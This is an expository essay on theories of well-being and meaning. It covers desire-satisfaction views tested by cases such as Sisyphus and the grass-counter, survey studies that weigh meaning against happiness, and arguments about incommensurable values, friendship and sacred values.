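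Her account of why people want meaning is harder to dismiss. She says people look at their own lives from the outside and want to see something that others could appreciate. She connects this with the wish not to be alone. An inventor everyone scorns may keep going because she thinks her work is good and that others may one day understand it. Merely feeling that one's life has worth doesn't satisfy the wish for a life others could appreciate, just as feeling that one has company doesn't satisfy the wish for company.

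A desire theorist can accept all of this, because someone who wants to do worthwhile work, and is wrong about its worth, does not have what she wants. But to use this answer, the theorist needs to know what makes work worthwhile, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the desire has been fulfilled. The answer also applies only to people who have that desire. If Sisyphus wants to roll stones and doesn't care whether it is worth doing, then according to the theory, nothing is missing from his life.

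### The man who counts grass

Sisyphus owes his desire to a drug, and our suspicion of the drug may affect our judgement of his life. John Rawls (1971) gives an example without a drug, in which a man's only desire is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for this man if he enjoys nothing else and nobody can change his condition. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) adds that the man knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics and still prefers to count.

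Bruckner observes in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* that the example seems absurd because it is hard to understand what the man sees in the activity. We could suppose that he notices how the grass thins out under the trees and has begun to guess the totals before he counts. The more such details we add, the less pointless his hobby looks, and the less useful it is as an example of a pointless desire. If we add nothing, and he sees nothing in the grass himself, he begins to resemble the man with the radios. The example is a good test only if the grass attracts him and he sees no merit in it beyond that.

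Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, accepts that counting grass is good for the man who wants to do it. He defends the additive form of the desire theory, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, so some satisfactions are bad on balance. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets what he wants, then falls ill and has many more desires frustrated. Counting grass needn't have such consequences. Heathwood grants that the counter's life lacks excellence, but he treats excellence and well-being as separate scales. He makes the same point about twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music and the other listening to Mozart on headphones. If they want what they are hearing equally strongly, and all else is equal, he thinks they are equally well off.

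Heathwood adds that we would probably harm the grass-counter by refusing to let him count. That seems right, but stopping him would make him miserable, which nearly everyone agrees is bad for people, so the harm doesn't show that counting is as good for him as anything else he might have wanted equally strongly. A better test is to compare him with a twin who is just as absorbed in mathematics and just as content. Heathwood has to say that the brothers are equally well off. Most parents would rather their son were the mathematician, but Heathwood can explain this, since he thinks we want the people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off.

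Heathwood takes this separation far in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* (2020). In his example, an eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. The offer includes a pill that would make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would then have. Heathwood thinks you would be better off in it, but he says he would turn the offer down and that refusing doesn't seem irrational.

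Parfit and Heathwood judge each life by the desires the person would have while living it, rather than by the desires the person has now. Parfit supports this with the example of a man who stays at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and is glad of it all evening. Had he gone to the party, he would have been glad of that. If only his actual desires counted, whichever evening he chose would turn out to be the better one. By Parfit and Heathwood's rule, the gods benefited Sisyphus by drugging him, even if he would have begged them not to.

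If a reasonable person can turn down a life in which he would be better off, he wants more from his life than well-being. Another reply to Wolf, then, is that desire determines well-being and meaning is a separate good. Sisyphus can then be very well off while leading a meaningless life. Wolf partly agrees, since she distinguishes meaning from both happiness and morality, though she thinks a fully successful life includes meaning. The reply protects the desire theory of well-being but makes it less important. Someone who ranks lives or policies only by how well they satisfy desires may now be leaving out something that people have good reason to want for themselves and their children. Surveys can measure how much happiness people would give up for meaning, but treating meaning as a separate good doesn't explain why writing a good book contributes to it and rolling a stone doesn't.

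### Restricting the desires that count

Desire theorists who find Heathwood's verdict too hard to accept can count fewer desires. Parfit does so because of the harmless drug that gives its user a strong craving every morning. He can't simply exclude every desire a person would rather not have, because someone in great pain would rather not have his intense desire for it to stop, and the rule would imply that the pain isn't bad for him. Parfit instead proposes to count only *global* desires, which concern a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. This excludes the addict's daily cravings but keeps his preference for a life without addiction.

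Heathwood (2020) doubts both Parfit's example and his solution. On Parfit's account of pleasure, an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injections cannot be neutral, contrary to what he stipulates. If they are pleasant, harmless and always available, the habit looks much like drinking coffee every morning. Heathwood also finds the phrase "considered as a whole" unclear, since a person can consider a single morning's injection as a whole.

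Whoever is right about the addict, the restriction doesn't exclude the desires of Sisyphus or the grass-counter. The addict's cravings conflict with what he wants for his life overall, but Sisyphus wants both to roll this stone and to spend his life rolling stones.

A more popular restriction is to count what a person would want if she were better informed. Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a man's good on the whole is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw, and vividly imagined, the consequences of everything he could do. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, and sees which desires survive. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want you to want, given your actual situation. Railton imagines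 a traveller called Lonnie who is ill and dehydrated and craves milk, which would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead. Murphy (1999) found an apparent consensus among defenders of desire theories that such hypothetical desires were the ones that counted.

Lonnie's mistake can be corrected with information, but the grass-counter hasn't made one, because Parfit stipulates that he already knows his alternatives. The gods could likewise make Sisyphus's desire strong enough to survive however much he learned about stones. Parfit points out that Sidgwick saw this difficulty and rejected the view that people often quote from him. Sidgwick concluded that what is ultimately good for someone is what he would desire if his desires were "in harmony with reason", which assumes that some things are worth desiring and others are not. A defender of idealised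 preferences might reply that real people, once informed, never want to spend their lives counting grass. Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the theory gives the wrong answer in the imaginary case has already abandoned it.

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether the informed adviser makes sense. To compare two lives fairly, she would need to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that she could not know some lives this way. If a woman has known only her own closed religious community, her experiences depend partly on not knowing any other way to live, and an adviser who knows many other ways cannot have those experiences. The adviser might forget each life before trying the next, but she would have to remember them all at the end, and it is unclear whether she could weigh them accurately from a single point of view.

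Rosati added that what a life is like depends on the temperament of the person living it. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would need a combination of traits that no single person could have. Even if such an adviser were possible, appreciating so many lives would change her so much that it is hard to see why her wishes should determine what is good for the person she used to be.

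Railton's version avoids part of this objection because it counts only what the adviser wants for her ordinary self, not her own new tastes. But she might want things for that self that don't benefit it, such as sacrifices for strangers. If we tell her to consider only what is good for that self, we have used the notion that her preferences were supposed to explain.

### Good because wanted, or wanted because good

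Wolf raises a related difficulty for the view that a project is worthwhile if an ideal judge, who is rational, perceptive and knowledgeable, would value it. If the judge's reaction *makes* the project worthwhile, we need to know why an imaginary person can do this when real people cannot. If the judge only *detects* its worth, we still don't know what worth is.

These two readings could agree about every case. Parfit imagines that everyone who knows the facts wants not to be deceived. A desire theorist thinks that deception is bad for people because they don't want it. An objective list theorist, who holds that some things are good or bad for people whatever they want, thinks that people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them. A survey of preferences couldn't show which theorist is right, even if everyone surveyed were well informed.

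It helps to ask what would happen if the attitude went away. Some drugs leave people with the same sensations but stop them from minding, and Parfit notes that we would regard these as effective painkillers. This suggests that a pain is bad because the person dislikes it. Deception seems different. If a drug stopped a man from caring whether his wife lied to him, few people would say it had removed everything bad about the lies. Taylor in effect treats the gods' drug as a painkiller, whereas for Wolf it is more like the drug that stops the husband from caring. So the answer may differ between goods. Desire plausibly explains why chocolate is good for someone who likes it, but less plausibly explains, on its own, the value of honesty or worthwhile work.

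This view needs an account of worth, and Wolf admits that she has none that satisfies her. She doubts that a community's approval can create value, because if one person can be mistaken, so can five thousand. She also thinks Tolstoy was wrong during the period when he could see no value in his own novels. She goes only as far as suggesting that useful or challenging activities are better candidates than mechanical ones, and that devotion should be in proportion to its object, so a goldfish's comfort may be worth something without being worth devoting a whole life to. When people ask who is to say what has value, she answers "No one in particular". She thinks we do better by pooling our experience and staying ready to revise our judgements.

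She also expects that almost anything a significant number of people have valued over a long time really is valuable. If people's attractions are good evidence of worth, then someone who works with preference models can use a record of what people want to help find worthwhile things, even if wanting those things isn't what makes them worthwhile. The evidence would be weakest for desires like the drugged Sisyphus's, whose cause has nothing to do with any merit in what he desires.

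Objective theories also have to account for people who don't care about the good things in their lives. Suppose the grass-counter gives in to his family, takes a job in a mathematics department and proves important theorems without caring about any of them. The simplest objective list theory implies that his achievements still make his life go better for him, which is hard to believe. Wolf notes that a conscripted soldier or an alienated housewife may know that their work is valuable and still reasonably feel that their lives lack meaning.

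Hybrid theories of well-being require both that a thing be worthwhile and that the person have a favourable attitude to it, much as Wolf does for meaning. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that these theories are appealing because they avoid the problem of worthless desires and don't imply that people benefit from things they don't care about. But a strict hybrid theorist must say that the grass-counter gains nothing from mathematics, because he doesn't care about it, and nothing from counting, because it is worthless, even though he is surely better off happily counting grass than miserably doing mathematics. The hybrid theorist can allow that enjoyment is worth something whatever its source, which gives the desire theorist part of what he wanted. She would still have to explain, in a way that could matter to the man himself, why mathematics is worth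 more than counting grass.

### The shape of a life

The examples so far have concerned what people want, but the order in which good and bad things happen to them may matter too. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), J. David Velleman describes two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves through struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines into misery. Velleman thinks most of us would judge the first life better, even if the two contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. Suppose we score the well-being in four decades of each life.

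| | First decade | Second | Third | Fourth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising life | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Falling life | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

A sum cannot rank one life above the other, because changing the order of the numbers doesn't change their total. Squaring each score before adding still produces a tie, at 120 each, and so does any other rule that converts the scores one at a time. We could break the tie by giving later decades more weight. Multiplying the four scores by 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives the rising life 60 and the falling life 40.

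Velleman compares two lives that each contain ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. In one, the bad years become the foundation of the later happiness. In the other, the person writes them off as a dead loss. The two lives score the same in every year, so their totals are equal even if later years get more weight. Velleman's point is that the lives differ in what the bad years led to, not that later years count for more.

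A utility function over *whole lives* can represent all of these differences. It assigns a number to each complete life, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't require that number to be the sum of numbers for the life's parts. We could give the rising life 1 and the falling life 0. Or we could start with the sum and add the last decade's score minus the first's, which gives 26 for the rising life and 14 for the falling one. We could distinguish the two marriages by describing each life in enough detail to include what became of the bad years. The objection about representation therefore succeeds against models that add up separately scored moments, but not against preference models in general.

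Another option is to keep the addition. In *A new well-being atomism*, Hersch and Weltman (2022) argue that the value of a life depends solely on the value of its moments, but that an account of momentary value can capture the relationships between them. On a view like this, the last decade of the rising life might score 10 instead of 8 because it redeems the earlier struggles. The rising life would then total 22 and the other life 20, so Velleman's assumption that the two sums are equal would be false. This method resembles writing a person's motive into the description of an outcome, and it has a similar drawback. Nobody can score the last decade without knowing about the others, so a reward function that scores each step with no record of earlier ones could not use this method.

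Neither method explains why the rising life is better. Someone might prefer the falling life because she wants her best years while she is young and healthy. Few people would call her preference a mistake, though they might say that of the grass-counter's. A person's wishes may therefore do more to determine which shape of life is good for her than which activities are worthwhile.

Parfit would rather have fifty superb years than an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, although the long life contains a greater sum of satisfied desire if it lasts long enough. Heathwood (2020) responds with a series of lives that starts with the fifty years. Each life is twice as long as the one before, and its years are about 95 per cent as good, so its total is about 1.9 times as large. Every step looks like an improvement, but a person who accepts them all is committed to ranking a very long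 life that is barely worth living above the fifty superb years.

If a utility function ranks the fifty superb years above the last life in the series, it cannot rise at every step. At least once, it must fail to rank a life above the previous one, even though the new life is twice as long and only slightly worse from year to year. Heathwood concludes that the long, drab life is better. Someone who sides with Parfit has to reject one of the steps, perhaps the one where the years no longer have room for love or achievement.

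## Surveys of how people trade meaning against other goods

If meaning is a good separate from happiness, economists can include both in a utility function and ask people how much of one they would give up for the other. Economists who work with happiness surveys have often taken a simpler approach, treating a person's answer to a question such as "How satisfied are you with your life?" as a measure of utility. This assumes that people choose whatever they expect to make them happiest or most satisfied. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested this assumption by surveying 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative telephone sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

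### The job with less sleep

One question offered two jobs that differed only in pay and hours. The first paid $80,000 and left time for 7.5 hours of sleep. The second paid $140,000 but meant working unusual hours and getting about six hours of sleep. Respondents said which job they thought would give them "a happier life as a whole" and which they thought they would choose. In Denver, 87 per cent gave the same answer to both questions. Another 12 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would choose the higher-paid job, while only 1 per cent did the reverse. Careless answers would probably have been split more evenly. As a check, the students also chose between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment was at stake, and only 5 per cent gave different answers to the two questions.

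Across all the scenarios, the students' answers about what they would choose and what would make them happier matched 83 per cent of the time. They matched least often when the students chose between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career. Among those who expected one path to make them happier than the other, 35 per cent expected to be happier following the passion but said they would choose the practical career. Only 3 per cent did the opposite.

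So people have preferences about more than their own happiness, but when they gave up happiness, it wasn't usually for something nobler. In all seven scenarios that set money against another good, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. One scenario offered a choice between a career that promised influence and fame after death and an easier life with a good income. In Denver, 14 per cent expected to be happier with the career but would choose the easier life, and 2 per cent did the reverse.

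The students also rated each pair of options on their own happiness and on eleven other aspects of life, including health, fun, social status and a sense of purpose. Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how strongly each rating was associated with the choice, holding the other ratings constant. One extra point for happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a shift of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale. The shift for purpose was 0.12, the second largest. Control over one's life and the happiness of one's family came next, at 0.08 each. Happiness ratings alone accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. In the choice between passion and career, however, adding them raised it from 24 to 37 per cent.

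Some psychologists regard choices that go against expected happiness as mistakes, made by people who pay too much attention to salaries and too little to how they will feel. Only 7 per cent of the students thought that any mismatches in their own answers were mistakes, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. This doesn't settle the matter, because people can be wrong about their own mistakes. The results of a small pilot at the end of a repeat survey are harder to explain as mistakes. It asked students to compare a world in which women had gained wider political and economic freedoms with one in which they hadn't. Some students expected to be happier in the world without those freedoms but chose the world with them, and they significantly outnumbered those who did the reverse. A student who made that choice may have judged her own feelings correctly and thought that other people's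 freedom mattered more.

### Putting a weight on meaning

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues listed meaning as a separate aspect of well-being in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012), a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2014. They were addressing the practical problem of how to weigh different measures of well-being against each other. In 2011 Britain's statistical office began asking people how satisfied they were with their lives, how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before, and how worthwhile they felt the things they did were. If a policy raises the worthwhile score but lowers the happiness score, nobody can tell whether people are better off without deciding how much each score counts.

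The economists estimate relative marginal utilities. The marginal utility of an aspect of life is the rate at which utility rises with a small increase in that aspect, when everything else stays the same. Utility has no natural unit, so only the ratios between these rates matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's marginal utility is 0.4 for meaning and 0.2 for happiness. One point of meaning is then worth two points of happiness to her. If a new job would raise her meaning by one point and lower her happiness by one point, her utility would change by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so she would prefer to take it. If the job lowered her happiness by three points instead, the change would be 0.4 − (3 × 0.2) = −0.2, and she would prefer to stay in her current job.

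To estimate real weights, the team compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. Their main analysis used online answers from 4,608 American adults, a varied but not representative sample. On each screen, respondents imagined a personal decision between two options whose consequences would differ over the next four years. A table listed two to six aspects and showed which option would be slightly, somewhat or much higher on each. Respondents were to assume that the options were equal in every other way. They then marked which option they preferred, and how strongly, on a six-point scale. A computer picked the aspects and their ratings at random, so the team could estimate how much each aspect affected the answers. In other questions, respondents voted on a policy that would change the same aspects for everyone in the country.

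A weight of 0.32 means that switching an aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other moves the average answer by 32 per cent of the scale. The table gives a selection, with ranks among the 108 aspects that appeared in both kinds of question.

| Aspect | Personal choice: weight (rank) | Policy vote: weight (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
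| Your health | 0.42 (3) | 0.29 (6) |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 (4) | 0.35 (2) |
| Your sense that your life is meaningful and has value | 0.32 (10) | 0.27 (9) |
| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 (11) | 0.18 (53) |
| Your sense that you are making a difference and helping others | 0.29 (18) | 0.32 (4) |
| Feeling that the things you do are worthwhile | 0.28 (20) | 0.24 (23) |
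| How happy you feel | 0.26 (39) | 0.23 (24) |
| Your sense of purpose | 0.25 (47) | 0.21 (35) |
| How much beauty you experience | 0.11 (97) | 0.04 (101) |
| How often you are so engaged that you lose track of time | 0.09 (102) | 0.01 (106) |

In personal choices, meaning counts for about 1.2 times as much as feeling happy. Purpose and feeling happy count about equally, with a gap smaller than the margin of error. The welfare of family ranks very high, although the top item also includes the respondent's own well-being. The happiness of friends has a weight of only 0.19.

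The two items closest to an evening with Euclid's proof scored low. Respondents had to assume that everything else was equal, including how happy, interested and fulfilled they would be. That instruction may have excluded much of what people value in losing themselves in a book, so the low scores may not mean that people care little for beauty or absorption.

Happiness had nearly four times the weight of purpose among the Cornell students, but the two had almost equal weight in the later survey. Part of the reason may be that the students judged for themselves how happy each option would make them. If they expected an option to make them happier because of something the survey didn't ask about, the analysis counted that factor's influence as part of the weight of happiness. The team thought such omissions had probably exaggerated that weight. In the later survey, a computer set how the options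 differed.

People may also describe themselves more flatteringly when the choice is abstract. Social status had a positive weight among students choosing between careers, colleges and other concrete options, but a weight of −0.06 in the later survey, as if people wanted less of it. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that respondents were reporting the preferences they would like to have. The same tendency could partly explain the high weight on meaning. It makes the answers less useful for predicting choices, but may make them more useful for learning what people think is worth having.

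The weights are also averages over people who disagree. The weights in personal choices were broadly similar across the demographic groups that the team compared, but meaning and purpose were among the exceptions. Meaning ranked 5th for men and 29th for women, and 7th for people with higher incomes but 24th for those with lower ones. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among everyone else. An average exchange rate between purpose and happiness may therefore describe few people in either group. People may also use the scales differently. *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment* notes that a move from 6 to 7 in life satisfaction may not mean the same change in utility for everyone.

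### Feeling good or feeling worthwhile

In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) found a different ranking when they asked people in Britain and the United States to trade levels of happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. Their 2015 discussion paper put the sample at nearly 13,000. On average, people preferred every kind of happiness to every other good except health. They also preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives or feeling that what they did was worthwhile.

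In the American survey, people valued life satisfaction more than feeling happy, and feeling worthwhile was level with it or slightly ahead. Both teams found that people care about more than how they feel. Whether meaning outweighs happiness seems to depend on how the researchers describe the two and what else they include in the comparison.

It may also depend on who is answering. According to LSE's *Would you choose to be happy*, a summary of the 2017 study, richer people generally preferred money to happiness. In *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the two countries to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people healthy ones. Perhaps people who care about their health look after it, or people come to value what they already have. If the second explanation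 is right, someone's weights could shift as her life changed, and her current weights would be a poor guide to a very different life.

### Small changes and large losses

Even if a person's preferences never change, her weights hold only near her present situation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman's utility is 2 × ln(meaning) + ln(happiness), where ln is the natural logarithm, and that she scores 5 on both. Her weights are her marginal utilities, which are 2/5 = 0.4 for meaning and 1/5 = 0.2 for happiness, as in the earlier example. If she loses a tenth of a point of meaning, these weights imply that 0.2 more points of happiness would make up for it, which is close to the true figure of 0.21. If her meaning falls from 5 to 1, the weights imply that she needs 8 more points of happiness, but she actually needs 120, which is impossible on a ten-point scale.

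Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They show that, under a standard assumption about the shape of preferences, a large change that lowers the weighted total makes a person worse off, but one that raises it could make her better or worse off. A government could therefore use the weights to compare two modest changes to working hours, but not to justify a policy that made people much more cheerful while leaving their lives without purpose.

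The survey also had no "indifferent" box, and someone who thought that two goods could not be compared had to mark a preference or leave the survey. The answers show that people can rank modest changes in meaning when asked to, but they cannot show that everyone has a rate at which they would trade meaning for other goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* suggests instead that findings about well-being make more sense if people have no common scale of value. One such finding is that people sometimes choose options that won't make them happiest. That alone is weak support, since a utility function that includes both purpose and happiness predicts the same thing. People who refuse a trade no matter how much they are offered would be better evidence.

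### The word "sense"

The item on meaning is worded "your sense that your life is meaningful and has value". A Sisyphus who loved rolling his stone could score the maximum on it, and so could someone on Nozick's experience machine who believed she was writing a great novel. On Wolf's account, neither would have a meaningful life, because meaning also requires that the work be worth doing. Respondents may have assumed that the feeling would be accurate, in which case they were ranking meaning itself. The wording doesn't settle this, so the weight of 0.32 could apply to meaning, to the feeling of it, or to some mixture of the two.

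Closely related phrases also receive different weights. A life that is "meaningful and has value" gets 0.32, a sense of purpose gets 0.25, and feeling that one's life has direction gets 0.22. These may be different goods, or they may overlap, in which case adding their weights would count the same thing twice. Benjamin and colleagues propose testing for overlap by measuring how much people value an increase in each item separately, and then how much they value both increases together. If the joint increase is worth less than the sum of the two, the items overlap. The test could help economists make a better list, but they still wouldn't know what a respondent had in mind when she read the word "meaningful", which might have been her children or her faith.

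The weight people give meaning in a survey also can't show why meaning is worth having. A desire theorist and an objective list theorist can accept the same survey answers and still disagree about what explains them, as with Parfit's example of people who want not to be deceived.

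## Refusing to trade: friendship, sacred values and hard choices

A stranger offers a woman a million pounds to end her friendship with Eve. She refuses, would refuse ten million, and is offended that he asked. Surveys that put a weight on meaning rest on the assumption that people would trade one good for another at some rate, but she seems to have no such rate for her friendship with Eve.

Philosophers often describe friendship and money as incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reserves the word for things that share no unit of measurement, even if they can still be ranked. Greek mathematicians, for example, could see that a square's diagonal was longer than its side before they had a number for the ratio. On the usual view, two options are *incomparable* when neither is better and they are not equally good. Incomparability is the bigger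 problem for preference models because it would leave gaps in the ranking itself.

### What it takes to be a friend

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that the woman's refusal is part of what makes her Eve's friend. He holds that social conventions shape what friendship is, and that ours require friends to turn down such offers and to resent the suggestion that they might accept. On his view, someone open to a good price would have some other kind of relationship with Eve. Chang (2001) sets out and criticises this argument in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*.

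The same conventions permit less direct exchanges. Many people take a better-paid job in a distant city, knowing that a friendship will suffer, and nobody is indignant. Most people would refuse a lump sum to expose themselves to a known carcinogen, yet many accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. Raz explains the difference by what the acts symbolise. Someone who takes cash to stop seeing Eve treats her company as something for sale, whereas a job is part of a whole life in which work and friends compete for time.

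Raz then considers what the woman must believe about friendship and money for her refusal to express respect for Eve. She can't think that the money is better or that the two are equally good. If she thought friendship was better, she should be glad to buy a friend at a bargain price, but she would find buying a friend as objectionable as selling one. Raz concludes that she must think them incomparable. On his view, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends isn't mistaken, but he is incapable of having friends.

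Chang replies that a woman who thinks her friendship is worth more than a dollar is no less of a friend for thinking so. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is equally incomparable with friendship, so it is hard to see how believing this could express a higher regard for friendship. Chang suspects that Raz has confused this sense of "incomparable" with the everyday one, in which an incomparable pianist is far better than other pianists.

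It is also unclear whether people object to buying friends. Nobody can buy affection, so the question rarely comes up. Chang imagines a lonely person who could give God a yacht in return for a shared history with a friend, and thinks the person would and should accept.

Raz mentions a ranking that would explain why people refuse to trade in either direction. They might think it best to avoid exchanging friendship for cash, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. He accepts that this ranking fits their choices but doubts that it describes what they value. For a preference theorist, fitting the choices may be enough. "Losing Eve by selling the friendship" and "losing touch with Eve after moving for work" can count as different outcomes, as "studying Euclid for its own sake" and "studying Euclid for pay" did. A reasonable person could care about the difference,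 so the redescription passes Broome's test.

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson starts from the different ways in which people value things. They love their friends, respect strangers and use money, and Anderson thinks that to be valuable is to be something it is rational to value in one of these ways. She also holds that comparing the overall value of two goods has to serve some practical purpose, and that the goods are incomparable if there is no good reason to compare them. The comparison may be pointless, like ranking the ten billion greatest artworks of all time. Or the goods may play such different parts in a person's deliberations that comparing them directly makes no sense.

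Chang answers that almost any comparison could turn out to have a purpose. For example, a judge in a youth art competition might have to compare a comic verse with some subway graffiti. But choosing doesn't always require comparing overall value. Suppose the woman has a hundred pounds and must choose between a train ticket to visit Eve in hospital and a winter coat. She has to compare two ways of spending the money, but she can do that without deciding what Eve is worth.

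A utility function ranks options too, so it can represent her choice of the train ticket. Anderson's argument is a stronger objection to interpreting the numbers as amounts of a single thing, value, which Eve and the coat both supply. It therefore supports the charge that preference satisfaction fails to explain such choices more than the charge that it fails to represent them.

### Gambling with a friendship

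Risk is a harder problem for the formal theory. Suppose the woman gives her friendship with Eve absolute priority over money. Let A be the friendship plus ten pounds, B the friendship alone, and C the loss of the friendship. She prefers A to B and B to C. The continuity axiom requires her to value some gamble between A and C exactly as much as B.

Let *p* be the chance of ending up with C. If *p* is zero, the gamble is A, which she prefers to B. If *p* is even slightly higher, the gamble puts Eve at risk for ten pounds, and she prefers B. No value of *p* makes her indifferent. If we set the utility of A at 1 and of C at 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 1 − *p*. B's utility must be above 1 − *p* for every positive *p*, so it has to be at least 1. But she prefers A to B, so it must also be below 1, and no number satisfies both conditions.

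Her preferences form a *lexical* ordering, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. She ranks prospects by the chance of keeping Eve and considers money only when the chances are equal. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu used an ordering of this kind to show that some complete and transitive preferences have no utility function, not even an ordinal one.

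For every chance between 0 and 1 of keeping Eve, there is one prospect with ten pounds and one without. A utility function must give the prospect with the money a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different chances cannot overlap, because she prefers any prospect with a better chance of keeping Eve, whatever the money. Every interval contains a ratio of two whole numbers, so each chance would have its own ratio. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are such ratios, so no utility function can represent her preferences. A pair of numbers would work, with the first recording the chance of keeping Eve and the second the money.

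The usual reply is that hardly anyone has preferences like these. People who cross a road for a ten-dollar note slightly risk their own lives, and they take similar risks with their friends' lives. A woman who gave Eve absolute priority couldn't drive her across town to a cheaper restaurant. Most people would still make that drive if someone told them the odds of a fatal crash, so they probably don't take such risks only because they overlook them.

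A person can also refuse every sum of money for a friend without violating continuity. Suppose keeping Eve adds 1,000 to the woman's utility, and *m* pounds add *m*/(*m* + 1,000,000). The utility from money rises with *m* but never reaches 1, so no sum could make up for losing Eve. But ten pounds add about 0.00001, so she would accept a risk of just under one in a hundred million of losing Eve for ten pounds. For a billion pounds, she would accept a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

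A single utility function can represent someone who sincerely says "I wouldn't sell at any price", but not someone who would refuse even the smallest risk, whatever the reward. Experiments could help show whether real people are more like the first or the second.

### Paying people to give up what they hold sacred

Psychologists call a value sacred when people resist trading it for material benefits. Earlier laboratory studies of sacred values mostly gave American students unrealistic scenarios, and the students' commitments were fairly easy to shift. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

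Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, under the basic deal, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in a treaty that created two states. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. The basic deal already said that Israel would take in no refugees, so this concession was meant to be purely symbolic.

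The researchers separated "moral absolutists", who said that their people should never give up the thing in question no matter how great the benefit, from participants who opposed compromise less strongly. The absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees. Material benefits increased anger and support for violent opposition among the absolutists, but reduced both among the other participants.

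Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half when Israel made such a concession. Among the refugees, the odds of saying they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by about half.

Raz's account fits the absolutists' reaction to the money better than a high price or an absolute priority for land does, since the payment turns a painful concession into a sale. For a settler who valued the land at $500 billion, $100 billion would be too little, but it would still make the deal less bad. Someone who ranked land first and used money only to break ties would also prefer the paid deal, because both deals give up the same land. Ginges and colleagues add that sacred values need not be infinitely valuable, because people can weigh one against another.

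The experiment tells us less about what the absolutists would actually do. The deals were hypothetical, and participants were reporting their feelings to researchers, so some may have wanted to appear impossible to buy. But cash wasn't the only added benefit that made absolutists angrier. In another experiment with settlers, the offer of a life of peace and prosperity, without the threat of war or terrorism, did so too. The results are good evidence that absolutists were hostile to a certain kind of trade, but they don't show whether they objected to making the trade or to being seen to make it.

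Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, offered people real money, though for a much smaller act. They recruited 43 adults and scanned the brains of 32 of them. Participants first read statements such as "You are a Pepsi drinker" and "You are willing to kill an innocent human being". Each statement was then paired with its opposite, and participants chose one from each of the 62 pairs. After the scan, they learned that they could sell their answers by signing a document that stated the opposite.

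For each answer, a participant could name a price between $1 and $100 or refuse to sell. A dice roll then set an amount, and if it was higher than the price, the participant sold the answer for that amount. This gave participants a reason to name the lowest price they would accept. On average, they offered to sell 58.6 per cent of their answers, with individuals ranging from 8 to 100 per cent. Most responses were either $1 or a refusal.

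Berns and colleagues treated the answers that a person refused to sell as sacred to that person. But they paid each participant the average across all 62 answers, sold and unsold, so selling one more could add at most about $1.60. The researchers argue that a higher limit would have made little difference, because prices became rarer as they approached $100. Still, someone who refused to sell might have signed for $10,000. A refusal could therefore mean that the person wouldn't trade at all, or that their price was above a modest sum. It could also mean that they didn't want to give the researchers a signed statement that they would kill an innocent person.

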